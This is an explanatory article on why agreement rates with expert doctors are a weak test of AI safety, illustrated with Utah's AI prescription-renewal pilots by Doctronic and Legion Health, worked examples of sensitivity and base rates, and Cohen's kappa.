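# Why agreement with experts is a weak measure of whether an AI is safe to deploy

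## What an agreement rate is and why it is used

Utah will let an AI system move towards renewing psychiatric prescriptions on its own once doctors agree with its decisions often enough. The system belongs to Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic. It may handle only patients who are stable on a drug a clinician has already prescribed, such as a common antidepressant, and it may not change a dose or start a new drug. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The checks then become lighter in stages. To advance, the company must show agreement above 98% and later above 99%, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, which oversees the trial. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) described these plans on December 2, 2026, when the trial had not yet begun but was due to launch by the end of the year.

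State and federal law formally do not allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has other safeguards, including lists of excluded drugs and of symptoms that require a handover to a clinician, but each move to lighter checking depends on the agreement rate.

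An agreement rate, or concordance, is the share of cases in which an AI's decision matches the reference decision, which is an expert's decision on the same case. The measure is used for prescriptions and in many other fields. For example, a social media company can compare an AI's removals with those of its human moderators, and a law firm can compare the documents an AI selects as relevant with a lawyer's selection. In any of these uses, a system can reach a high rate while it misses many of the cases that matter most. A system that is better than the experts can also score badly, because every case in which it is right and they are wrong counts against it.

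### Matches and misses in 1,000 requests

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests to renew a prescription. Of these, 970 are safe to grant and 30 are not, perhaps because the patient has developed signs of mania or a severe side effect. The AI approves all 970 safe requests and 10 of the unsafe ones. It escalates the other 20, meaning it hands them to a human to decide.

| | Unsafe to grant | Safe to grant | Total |
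|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| AI approves | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

An expert who never errs, judging the same requests, would approve the 970 and hold back the 30. The AI matches the expert on all 970 approvals and on 20 of the 30 requests held back. They therefore agree on 990 of the 1,000 requests, an agreement rate of 99%.

The other measures come from the columns of the table. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to a class, here 30 unsafe requests in 1,000, or 3%. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe cases that the system catches, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. Lawyers call this measure recall and apply it to relevant documents instead of unsafe requests. Specificity is the share of truly safe cases that the system lets through, here 970 out of 970, or 100%. A miss is an unsafe case that the system approves, and the table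 has ten.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and an AI approves ten of those but judges every other request correctly. It agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time, yet it approves a third of the requests it should have stopped. The ten misses lower the agreement rate by only one percentage point because that rate is calculated over all 1,000 requests. They lower sensitivity, the share of unsafe requests that the AI stops, by 33 points because it is calculated over only the 30 unsafe ones.

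The agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. A more cautious system that caught all 30 unsafe requests but needlessly escalated ten safe ones would also match the expert in 990 cases. Its ten errors would delay some patients and take up some of a doctor's time, whereas each missed unsafe request gives a drug to someone who should not have it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) contains a similar pair of invented tests. Each agrees with the comparison method on 552 of 572 subjects, or 96.5%. But one finds 40 of the 59 subjects the comparison method marked as positive (67.8%), while the other finds 40 of 41 (97.6%). For this reason, the FDA discourages using overall agreement on its own.

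A table of this kind has only two rows, so whoever draws it up has to decide where to put escalations. Here an escalation counts as holding the request back. Other choices change the result.

The perfect expert is also a simplification. In a real trial, the reference decision comes from a doctor who is sometimes wrong, so it is not the same as the reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer. A reference standard might be a later outcome, or the verdict of a panel whose members do not know what the AI decided. The FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. When the comparison is with anything less, the calculations are the same, but the agency wants the results labelled "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" so that nobody mistakes them for measures of accuracy. Under that rule,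 a trial that compares an AI only with its reviewing doctors yields no estimate of sensitivity.

### Imitation, correctness and safety

People use the agreement rate to settle three separate questions: whether the AI imitates experts, whether it is right, and whether it can safely act without them.

An agreement rate is direct evidence of how well an AI imitates experts, at least for the experts who took part and the kind of cases they saw. It is much weaker evidence that the AI is correct. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how developers train and test medical AI, show that the same agreement data can fit a grader much less accurate than clinicians or one much more accurate. Their data come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing language models, in which the model GPT-4.1 grades the answers. HealthBench's developers had concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees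 with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid took the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three gave the same verdict in 66% of them. Nobody had established the truth in the rest, so Kaul and Khurshid calculated the extremes, assuming the unanimous verdicts were correct. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, its accuracy was 66% and the clinicians' about 88%. If it was right in every other case, its accuracy was 100% and theirs about 79%.

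Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because a new test will often disagree with the old method whether it is an improvement or a bad test. The FDA says no statistical method can distinguish these two cases from the comparison alone.

Whether a system is safe to use without supervision depends on more than how often it is right. A system that is right more often than a doctor may still be unfit to work alone if its few errors are grave or if it carries on where a doctor would have stopped to ask a question. A fairly crude system may be acceptable for a task in which mistakes are easy to spot and undo. The Utah Office of AI Policy reasons this way in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, where it writes that it becomes less willing to allow a trial as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to reverse. Even the question of whether a system is right can have several parts. *What Does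 It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a study of software that classifies bone marrow cells in patients with a blood cancer, points out that a model can do well on aggregate measures and still fail systematically on the rare cells that determine the diagnosis.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board in June about an earlier trial in the state. In that trial, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for a much wider range of drugs. The college wrote that agreement with the reviewing doctors does not by itself establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for tests of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems and whether it wrongly approves or denies refills. It also disputed the idea that renewals are routine. A doctor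 who renews a prescription may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, other drugs and whether the patient is taking the medicine, and the request is sometimes the first chance to notice that someone is getting worse.

### The case for measuring agreement

Regulators have good reasons to rely on agreement rates. The most practical is that the data cost little and arrive quickly. During the first stage of a trial like Utah's, a doctor already has to review every request to protect the patient. Recording whether the doctor would have done the same as the AI adds almost nothing to the cost, and a first figure is available within days. Evidence about patients' health would take months or years, and waiting for it would delay any improvement in access to care. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, and it hopes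 that automatic renewals will free clinicians for harder cases.

Measuring agreement is also a good way to expose gross failure. An AI that was wrong on one request in five would produce about 50 disagreements with competent doctors over 250 requests, and Utah's first threshold allows only four. Measuring agreement can reveal smaller problems too. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors in the Doctronic trial wanted more information before going ahead with 9% of the renewals the AI had recommended. The test also has consequences in Utah, where a company that misses its benchmark does not advance.

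Medical training is another precedent for using agreement. A senior doctor compares a junior doctor's decisions with what the senior would have done, and allows more independence as the two converge. Some scholars want to regulate AI along these lines. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license AI as states license clinicians, now that language models support diagnosis and treatment and a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. The analogy is attractive but weaker than it first appears. A supervisor who agrees with a trainee 50 times in a row also knows that the trainee has passed examinations and can explain a decision when asked. Trainees also see what happens to the patients they treat. Kaul and Khurshid found that this experience is almost entirely missing from the training of medical language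 models, which learn mainly from text. Fifty matches from a system that was trained differently, and probably goes wrong in different ways, justify less confidence about the fifty-first case.

The strongest argument, to my mind the hardest to answer, would be that there is often nothing better to compare with.

An unsafe renewal may do no visible harm for a long time, and if the AI withholds a drug, nobody learns how the patient would have fared on it. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that doctors also never see what would have happened under the treatment they did not choose. Some questions, such as whether a reply to a patient was kind or whether a post breaks a platform's rule on harassment, are entirely matters of human judgement, and no later event could answer them. The FDA accepts measures of agreement where no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one.

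Defenders of the measure can also answer the complaint that doctors disagree among themselves by measuring that disagreement and comparing the AI's with it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies that the office expects public reports to compare the rate of disagreement between AI and reviewers with a measured rate of disagreement between humans. If two doctors who judge the same requests differ on 5% of them, an AI that differs from a doctor on 5% is within the range of ordinary practice. This is a better test than the agreement rate alone, but it still measures only how well the AI imitates doctors. The AI's disagreements could be missed problems even if the doctors' were needless caution.

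### When nobody checks each case

The same software, with the same agreement rate, can assist a doctor or decide alone, depending on what happens after it produces an output. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set US doctors use to describe their services, grades autonomous software by how a doctor can intervene. At the lowest level, the software recommends an action and a doctor accepts or rejects it. At the middle level, the action will go ahead, but the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first. At the highest level, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a doctor steps in.

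Utah's refill trials begin close to the lowest level, with a doctor approving each prescription before it goes out. In the second phase, the AI may send the refill straight to the pharmacist, who can still refer it to a doctor. Legion Health describes fully autonomous care in narrow, well-defined areas as a later goal.

In the running example, the AI's ten misses are only proposals while a doctor reviews each request. If the doctor catches nine of them, one patient in the 1,000 receives a prescription that should not have gone out. Without the review, ten do. At 100,000 requests a year, that is 1,000 unsafe renewals instead of 100, yet the AI's agreement with a perfect expert is 99% with or without the review. The 20 escalated requests reach a doctor either way, but without the review nobody checks the 980 approvals, which include all ten misses.

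Later audits recover only part of the protection. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the plan for that trial's second phase is to check 10% of cases. A random sample of that size would include, on average, one of the ten misses, and the patient might already have taken the drug before a reviewer saw it. An audit can reveal a pattern of errors and lead the company to correct it for future patients, but it does not prevent the individual error.

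Keeping a doctor in place to review the AI's decisions is not necessarily safer, because reviewers tire and sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, according to which it is quite possible that AI alone will surpass doctors who use AI, at least in some parts of medicine. Where that happens, review would add errors as well as remove them. To decide whether to require review, a regulator needs to compare the harm that occurs with it and without it. The supervised stage of a trial shows only the harm with review, because the doctors correct the errors they notice before any patient is harmed.

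## How counting rules shape the figure: the Utah prescription pilots

Doctronic's trial in Utah grew partly out of a 2025 study by the company, in which its AI and human clinicians chose compatible treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. The result convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But the figure depends on what the researchers counted as compatible. Other ways of counting agreement in the same visits gave much lower results, and the figures from the trial itself also vary with the counting method.

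### One set of visits, four results

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All the researchers own equity in Doctronic. Each patient first described the problem to the AI in a text chat, and the AI wrote a note with a summary, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then received that note, spoke to the patient by video and wrote a second note. Seeing the AI's answer first may have drawn the clinicians towards it.

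A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, compared the two notes from each visit and answered four questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the two treatment plans compatible? | Yes in 496 of 500 visits (99.2%) |
| Does any of the AI's top four diagnoses match the clinician's? | Yes in 477 (95.4%) |
| Does the AI's top diagnosis match the clinician's? | Yes in 405 (81%) |
| How similarly would a physician understand the patient from the two notes? | 6.1 out of 10 on average |

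A single visit can count as agreement on one line of this table and disagreement on another. Hayat and colleagues print the notes from a visit by a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI listed a viral infection first and strep throat third. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 recorded a mismatch on the top diagnosis, a match on the top four, a match on the treatment plan and a similarity of 8 out of 10. It matched the treatment plans although the AI planned to give an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep, while the clinician chose to treat without waiting for a test. The clinician's written plan also consisted mainly of a remark that clinician and patient had gone over the plan from the intake, which was apparently the AI's own, so GPT-4 was partly comparing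 the AI's plan with itself.

There is a reasonable case for giving the treatment plan the most weight. Hayat and colleagues argue that diagnoses are often uncertain and that what matters is whether the patient gets safe and appropriate care. If one clinician calls an illness a "viral infection" and another calls it "viral pharyngitis", they will probably treat it the same way. But then the rule for comparing plans has to detect the differences that could harm a patient.

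### A language model as the judge

A language model can compare hundreds of pairs of notes at little cost, using written instructions that others can inspect. Hayat and colleagues print their instructions in full, but these are loose.

The judge has six grounds for treating two plans as consistent. One is that their core approach is similar, for instance because both rely on managing medication. Another is that one plan contains everything important in the other, plus more. The judge should call the plans inconsistent if one recommends a critical intervention that the other "explicitly avoided", but a plan that merely leaves the intervention out can still pass. This is a serious gap in a safety test, because a clinician or an AI that overlooks a problem will usually omit the treatment for it.

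Under the instructions, two diagnoses match if one is a complication of the other or directly related to it. The example given is "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis", a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. A doctor who suspects a clot will order an urgent scan, but one who sees only a swollen leg may not. GPT-4, the judge, was also instructed to reject diagnoses that would lead to fundamentally different treatment, so it had to choose between two conflicting rules. Nobody can easily check how it chose, because it had to answer only with a code.

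Hayat and colleagues describe the judge as blinded, but the instructions for the similarity score told GPT-4 that Doctronic had written one of the two notes. The styles also differ so much that a human reader could recognise the AI's notes after a few pairs.

That reader was a physician who reviewed 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found no match between the top diagnoses. (Since 405 of the 500 visits matched, there should have been only 95. Hayat and colleagues do not explain the difference.) In 36 of the 97, the physician decided that the two diagnoses were the same and the clinician had worded theirs vaguely. Counting those visits as matches would raise agreement on the top diagnosis from 81% to about 88%, without any change in what the AI or the clinicians did.

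Nobody reviewed the 405 matches in the same way. People checked a random sample of pairs while the researchers were developing the instructions, but the study gives no error rate from that check. Reviewing only the mismatches can only raise the figure, because it can reveal agreement that GPT-4 missed but not disagreement. If GPT-4 was wrong about 5% of the matches, or about 20 visits, correcting both kinds of error would leave agreement at 84%.

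The review also suggests that some mismatches counted against the AI when it had done better. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 of the 97 visits and the clinician's in nine. In one visit, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI listed kidney stones and a kidney infection as the most likely causes and recommended urine tests and a scan. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms. GPT-4 recorded disagreement on both the top diagnosis and the plan, but the physician preferred the AI's note. These preferences are weak evidence because the physician knew which notes came from the AI.

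Hayat and colleagues also cite a study of an AI made by the company K Health and used in virtual urgent care at the Cedars-Sinai hospital group. Its recommendations agreed with the clinicians' in 56.8% of 461 visits, yet expert reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the clinicians'. The two studies counted agreement differently, so Doctronic's 99.2% and K Health's 56.8% don't show that Doctronic has the better system.

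Hayat and colleagues concede that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy" and recommend a further test in which clinicians do not see the AI's note. They still conclude that Doctronic can assess patients "autonomously and safely".

### From the study to the contract

Doctronic cited the study in its proposal to Utah, writing that it showed the "tremendous potential and accuracy" of its model. The proposal is part of the contract that the company and the state signed in October 2025, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic attached the study to the proposal and quoted the 99.2% and the 81%, but not the similarity score or the warning about accuracy.

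The study also tested a different task from the one in the trial. Most of the study's patients had new complaints, such as coughs, rashes and infections, and needed a diagnosis. Patients in the trial already take one of about 190 drugs and want their prescription renewed. An AI could be good at diagnosing sinusitis and still miss a new kidney problem that makes an old prescription unsafe.

The contract divides the trial into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In the third phase, the review covers only a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month. Some press accounts describe the 250 as renewals within each class of drug, but the contract's figure is 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare places the 10% sample in the second phase instead of the third.

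The "physician concordance rate" is a benchmark in every phase, but the contract doesn't define concordance or set a required rate. A doctor who wants a blood test before renewing a prescription might count as agreeing or disagreeing. Without a required rate, officials can consider how serious the disagreements are, but nobody can tell in advance what result would stop the trial from advancing.

The contract does require Doctronic to report agreement separately for the requests its AI accepts and those it denies, which is more informative than a single rate. It also provides for a language model to judge the quality and safety of every patient interaction. In the third phase, doctors will review at most a tenth of the renewals, so if the model's instructions are as loose as those in the 2025 study, real errors could go unnoticed.

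### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. The overall agreement rate, counting both groups, is 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69, or about 85%.

Press reports on the results give percentages without the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

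| | Doctor wants more information or a human decision | Doctor finds renewal appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| AI recommends renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

The state's two percentages come from the rows of this table. The first column covers the 258 requests that the doctors thought should not go straight through. The AI recommended renewal for 65 of them, so it stopped only 75% of the requests that the doctors would have stopped. The FDA calls this kind of figure positive percent agreement, and it is much closer to what a patient would want to know than the 91%.

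TechTarget reports that for the 65 requests, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was appropriate. The requests were therefore not necessarily unsafe to grant, and someone who counted these responses as conditional approval could report 100% agreement with the AI's recommendations. About three months into the trial, Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the trial's progress. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

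More of the disagreements came from needless escalations (87) than from recommendations the doctors questioned (65). Doctronic could therefore raise its overall rate most quickly by making the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome."

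Any such change would also make the 91% out of date. The additional approvals would come from the 280 requests that the AI previously escalated, and the doctors thought that 193 of those did need a human. TechTarget reports a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford University that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

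### When either of two doctors can approve

Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. When the first doctor wanted more information about one of these requests, a second doctor looked at it.

Counting a recommendation as agreement when either of two doctors approves it raises the agreement rate almost automatically. Suppose each doctor independently objects to 9% of the AI's recommendations. Both approve 0.91 × 0.91 of them, or 83%. Both object to 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.8%, so at least one approves 99%. The same recommendations therefore score 83% if both doctors must approve and 99% if either one's approval is enough.

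In Utah, the first doctor questioned nine of every 100 recommendations, and the second doctor still had doubts about three of those nine. If the two doctors' objections had been independent, the second doctor would have questioned only 9% of the disputed cases instead of a third, so those cases must have been more doubtful than average. Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to expected disagreement between reviewers, but that cannot fully explain it.

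The second doctors also saw only the cases in which the first had objected. They would presumably have questioned some of the others too. Suppose they would have objected to 9% of all recommendations, as the first doctors did. In every 100 recommendations, three of their nine objections would be to cases the first doctor had also questioned, and six to cases the first doctor had approved. At least one doctor would then object to 15 of the 100, and both would approve 85.

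| Counting rule | Agreement if objections are independent | Agreement if they overlap as in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors must approve | 83% | 85% |
| Only the first doctor counts | 91% | 91% |
| Either doctor may approve | 99% | 97% |

The either-doctor rule is a reasonable way to check whether the AI's recommendations fall within the range of normal practice, but it makes less sense as a test of safety. If one doctor notices a dangerous interaction and another misses it, the second doctor's approval doesn't protect the patient, so someone has to find out which doctor was right.

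The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but gives no figures for either rate. The second opinions can't show how often doctors agree in general, because they cover only disputed cases. To measure that, two doctors would have to judge the same random selection of requests without seeing each other's answers.

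### The thresholds for Legion Health

For Legion Health's trial, the Utah Department of Commerce did set thresholds. Agreement must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, which doctors review only afterwards. The second threshold allows at most nine disagreements. After these 1,250 requests, the checks become monthly random samples.

Doctronic would have failed the first threshold with an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or even 97%, which shows that the thresholds are demanding if the state applies them strictly. The comparison is a little unfair because Legion's AI will handle a narrower group of patients and must escalate any case with signs of mania, suicidality, pregnancy or severe side effects.

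How demanding the thresholds are in practice depends on the counting rule, which the department's summary does not specify. Suppose a doctor objects to 12 of Legion's first 250 requests. Agreement is 95.2%, and the company does not advance. Then suppose a second doctor reviews those 12 and approves eight, about the same proportion as in the Doctronic trial. If either doctor's approval counts as agreement, only four disagreements remain, so agreement rises to 98.4% and the company advances, even though the AI's 250 decisions are the same.

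How the state counts escalations could matter just as much. Suppose the AI escalates 70 of the 250 requests and doctors consider 20 of those escalations needless. If needless escalations count as disagreements, the agreement rate cannot exceed 92%. If the state excludes all escalations, the AI can still pass with up to three disagreements over the remaining 180 requests. Escalating every doubtful case could then keep its score high. That might be safe, but it would leave the doctors with much of the work.

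Even a strict rule would not make 250 requests enough to reveal rare errors.

### The dispute over what a renewal involves

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the trial only after it went live. They also objected, as the American College of Physicians later did, that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement. Without a fresh assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

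The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argued that the trial was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. It added that the AI had to do its own comprehensive assessment, including questions about side effects and allergies. It also invited the board to help review the agreement rates and the data on escalations.

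Agreement rates cannot settle the board's objection, because the doctors in the trial judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI does not ask about a symptom, or the patient does not mention a new diagnosis, the doctor may agree with the AI because both are working from the same incomplete information.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes what such a file can lack. Doctronic checks a database of dispensed prescriptions, but a full health record might show declining kidney function, a pregnancy or a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient on a common type of antidepressant. It might also show that another doctor had stopped the drug. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the trial covers.

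Even so, the office recommended against requiring access to health records. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it note their reasons when they decline. The office pointed out that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Doctors covering for colleagues may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of the state's adults.

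The board was therefore comparing the AI with a careful reassessment by a doctor, while the office was comparing it with the care many patients actually receive. The trial's agreement rate doesn't reflect either comparison, because it compares the AI with doctors reviewing the AI's own file.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs, and requiring questions about bleeding before the AI renews any of three drugs that prevent clots. The office's stated reason was that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several drugs on the list. It did not mention agreement rates. Clinical experts had already reviewed the list and removed other drugs before the trial began. In this case, people found the risks by thinking about what each drug can do, without waiting for a disagreement to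 appear in the data.

### The expansion in October 2026

Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase seven months after it started, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state had begun an independent review of the results.

In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new services include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

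One of the new pilots goes beyond renewals. An AI from Nolla Health will write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

The Doctronic results came from the company's own doctors, one weakness that outside evaluators could correct. But the evaluators will still need a rule for counting agreement, and that rule is harder to write for initial prescriptions than for renewals. A renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision, while two good doctors treating acne might choose different creams, or the same cream at different strengths. If the evaluators accept any recognised alternative, as GPT-4 was instructed to do in the 2025 study, the agreement rate could again be near 99%. If they require the same drug and dose, even two competent doctors might often be counted as disagreeing.

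## How lopsided base rates inflate agreement

Most prescription renewals are safe to grant, so an AI that approves nearly everything will agree with a careful doctor nearly all the time. This is true even if the doctor never errs and agreement is counted strictly. It is also true in other fields where the important cases are rare, such as content moderation, where few posts break a platform's rules.

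### Agreement as a weighted average

If the reference decision is always right, the agreement rate is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of unsafe and safe cases:

agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In the running example, with 3% of requests unsafe, the formula gives 0.03 × 0.67 + 0.97 × 1, or 99%. Sensitivity contributes about two of those 99 percentage points, and even perfect sensitivity would contribute only three. As unsafe requests become rarer, the first term shrinks towards zero and the agreement rate approaches specificity.

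A rule that approves every request without reading it has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. When 3% of requests are unsafe, this rule agrees with a perfect expert 97% of the time. The table compares it with the AI from the running example and with a cautious AI that stops every unsafe request but also escalates 3% of the safe ones.

| Agreement rate when unsafe requests make up: | 50% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
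|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket rule (stops no unsafe requests) | 50% | 90% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Running example (stops 67%) | 83% | 97% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Cautious AI (stops 100%) | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

When half the requests are unsafe, the agreement rate ranks the three sensibly. When only 0.5% are unsafe, the cautious AI ranks last, below the blanket rule of approving every request. The blanket rule would then pass both of the thresholds Utah set for Legion Health, 98% and 99%, while the cautious AI would miss even the 98% threshold. Unsafe requests may well be that rare among Legion's patients, because they must be stable on their drug.

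The score of a blanket rule, such as approving every request, is a useful baseline for any agreement rate. In the first five months of the Doctronic trial, the doctors thought about 74% of requests could go straight through. Approving everything would have produced about 74% agreement, so the AI's 85% was about 11 points better. In a clinic where 97% of requests are safe, an AI with 97% agreement does no better than the baseline.

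*Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016), by an FDA statistician, gives another example. One test detects 85% of the people who have a condition and correctly clears 75% of those who don't. A second test comes out positive for 5% of people whether or not they have the condition, so its results don't help identify who has it. If 20% of the people tested have the condition, both tests are right 77% of the time.

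### Correcting for chance

Two raters would agree on some cases even if neither looked at them. If each independently says yes to half of all cases, they will agree half the time. If each says yes to 90%, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), as Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If an AI and a doctor each hold back 3% of requests, but never the same ones, they still agree on 94%.

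In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that takes chance agreement into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. In the running example, the AI holds back 2% of requests and the expert 3%. If they chose independently, they would both hold back 0.02 × 0.03 of the requests, or 0.06%, and both approve 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06%. Chance agreement is the sum of these, about 95.1%. Observed agreement is 99%, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.80.

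For the blanket rule, chance agreement is 1 × 0.97, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The agreement rates of the rule and the AI differ by two percentage points, but measured by kappa, the AI has some skill and the rule has none. Doctronic's five-month results, with 85% agreement, give a kappa of about 0.61.

However, kappa values are hard to interpret. Researchers often use a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces the scale but warns that it doesn't help much in interpreting what an assessment means clinically. The AI in the running example has "substantial" agreement on this scale but misses a third of the unsafe requests. Similarly, in a real study, *AI's Accuracy in Extracting Learning Experiences From Clinical Practice Logs*, researchers used a language model to identify students'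 learning experiences from their written logs. Kappa was 0.65, which the researchers called substantial, but the model found only 62% of the experiences the students had reported.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two sets of 100 cases. Both raters say yes to 40 cases and no to 45 in the first set, and yes to 80 and no to 5 in the second. They agree on 85 cases each time, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 because the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 78%.

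The paradox appears in current work on medical AI. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians rating the labels that language models had given to health queries gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Kappa can even reverse a ranking by raw agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct agreed on 89% of those from one small model, very few of which were correct, and on 83% of those from a larger one. But kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.62 compared with 0.66.

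Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Vach and Gerke think critics have exaggerated the problem, since any reasonable measure must depend on the base rate as well as the agreement rate. The example with a kappa of 0.32 supports them. One rater said no to ten cases and the other to 15, but both said no to only five. If "no" means that a patient should not have a drug, the low kappa is a better warning than the 85% agreement rate.

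Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they say yes, which is harder to defend. Shankar and Bangdiwala show two tables with 60% agreement. In both, one rater says yes to 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when the other rater says yes to 70 cases and 0.26 when the other says yes to 30. An AI that is systematically more lenient than the doctors could get a higher kappa as a result.

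For a safety regulator, the main trouble is that kappa also changes with the base rate and does not show which kind of error an AI makes. Here is kappa for two of the systems from the first table:

| Kappa when unsafe requests make up: | 50% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (stops 67%) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cautious AI (stops 100%) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

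Both systems behave the same way in every column. When 0.5% of requests are unsafe, the cautious AI escalates all five unsafe requests in every 1,000, along with about 30 safe ones, so the expert would disagree with most of its escalations. Kappa gives needless escalations and missed dangers equal weight, although their consequences differ greatly, so the AI that misses a third of the unsafe requests scores far higher than the cautious AI, which misses none.

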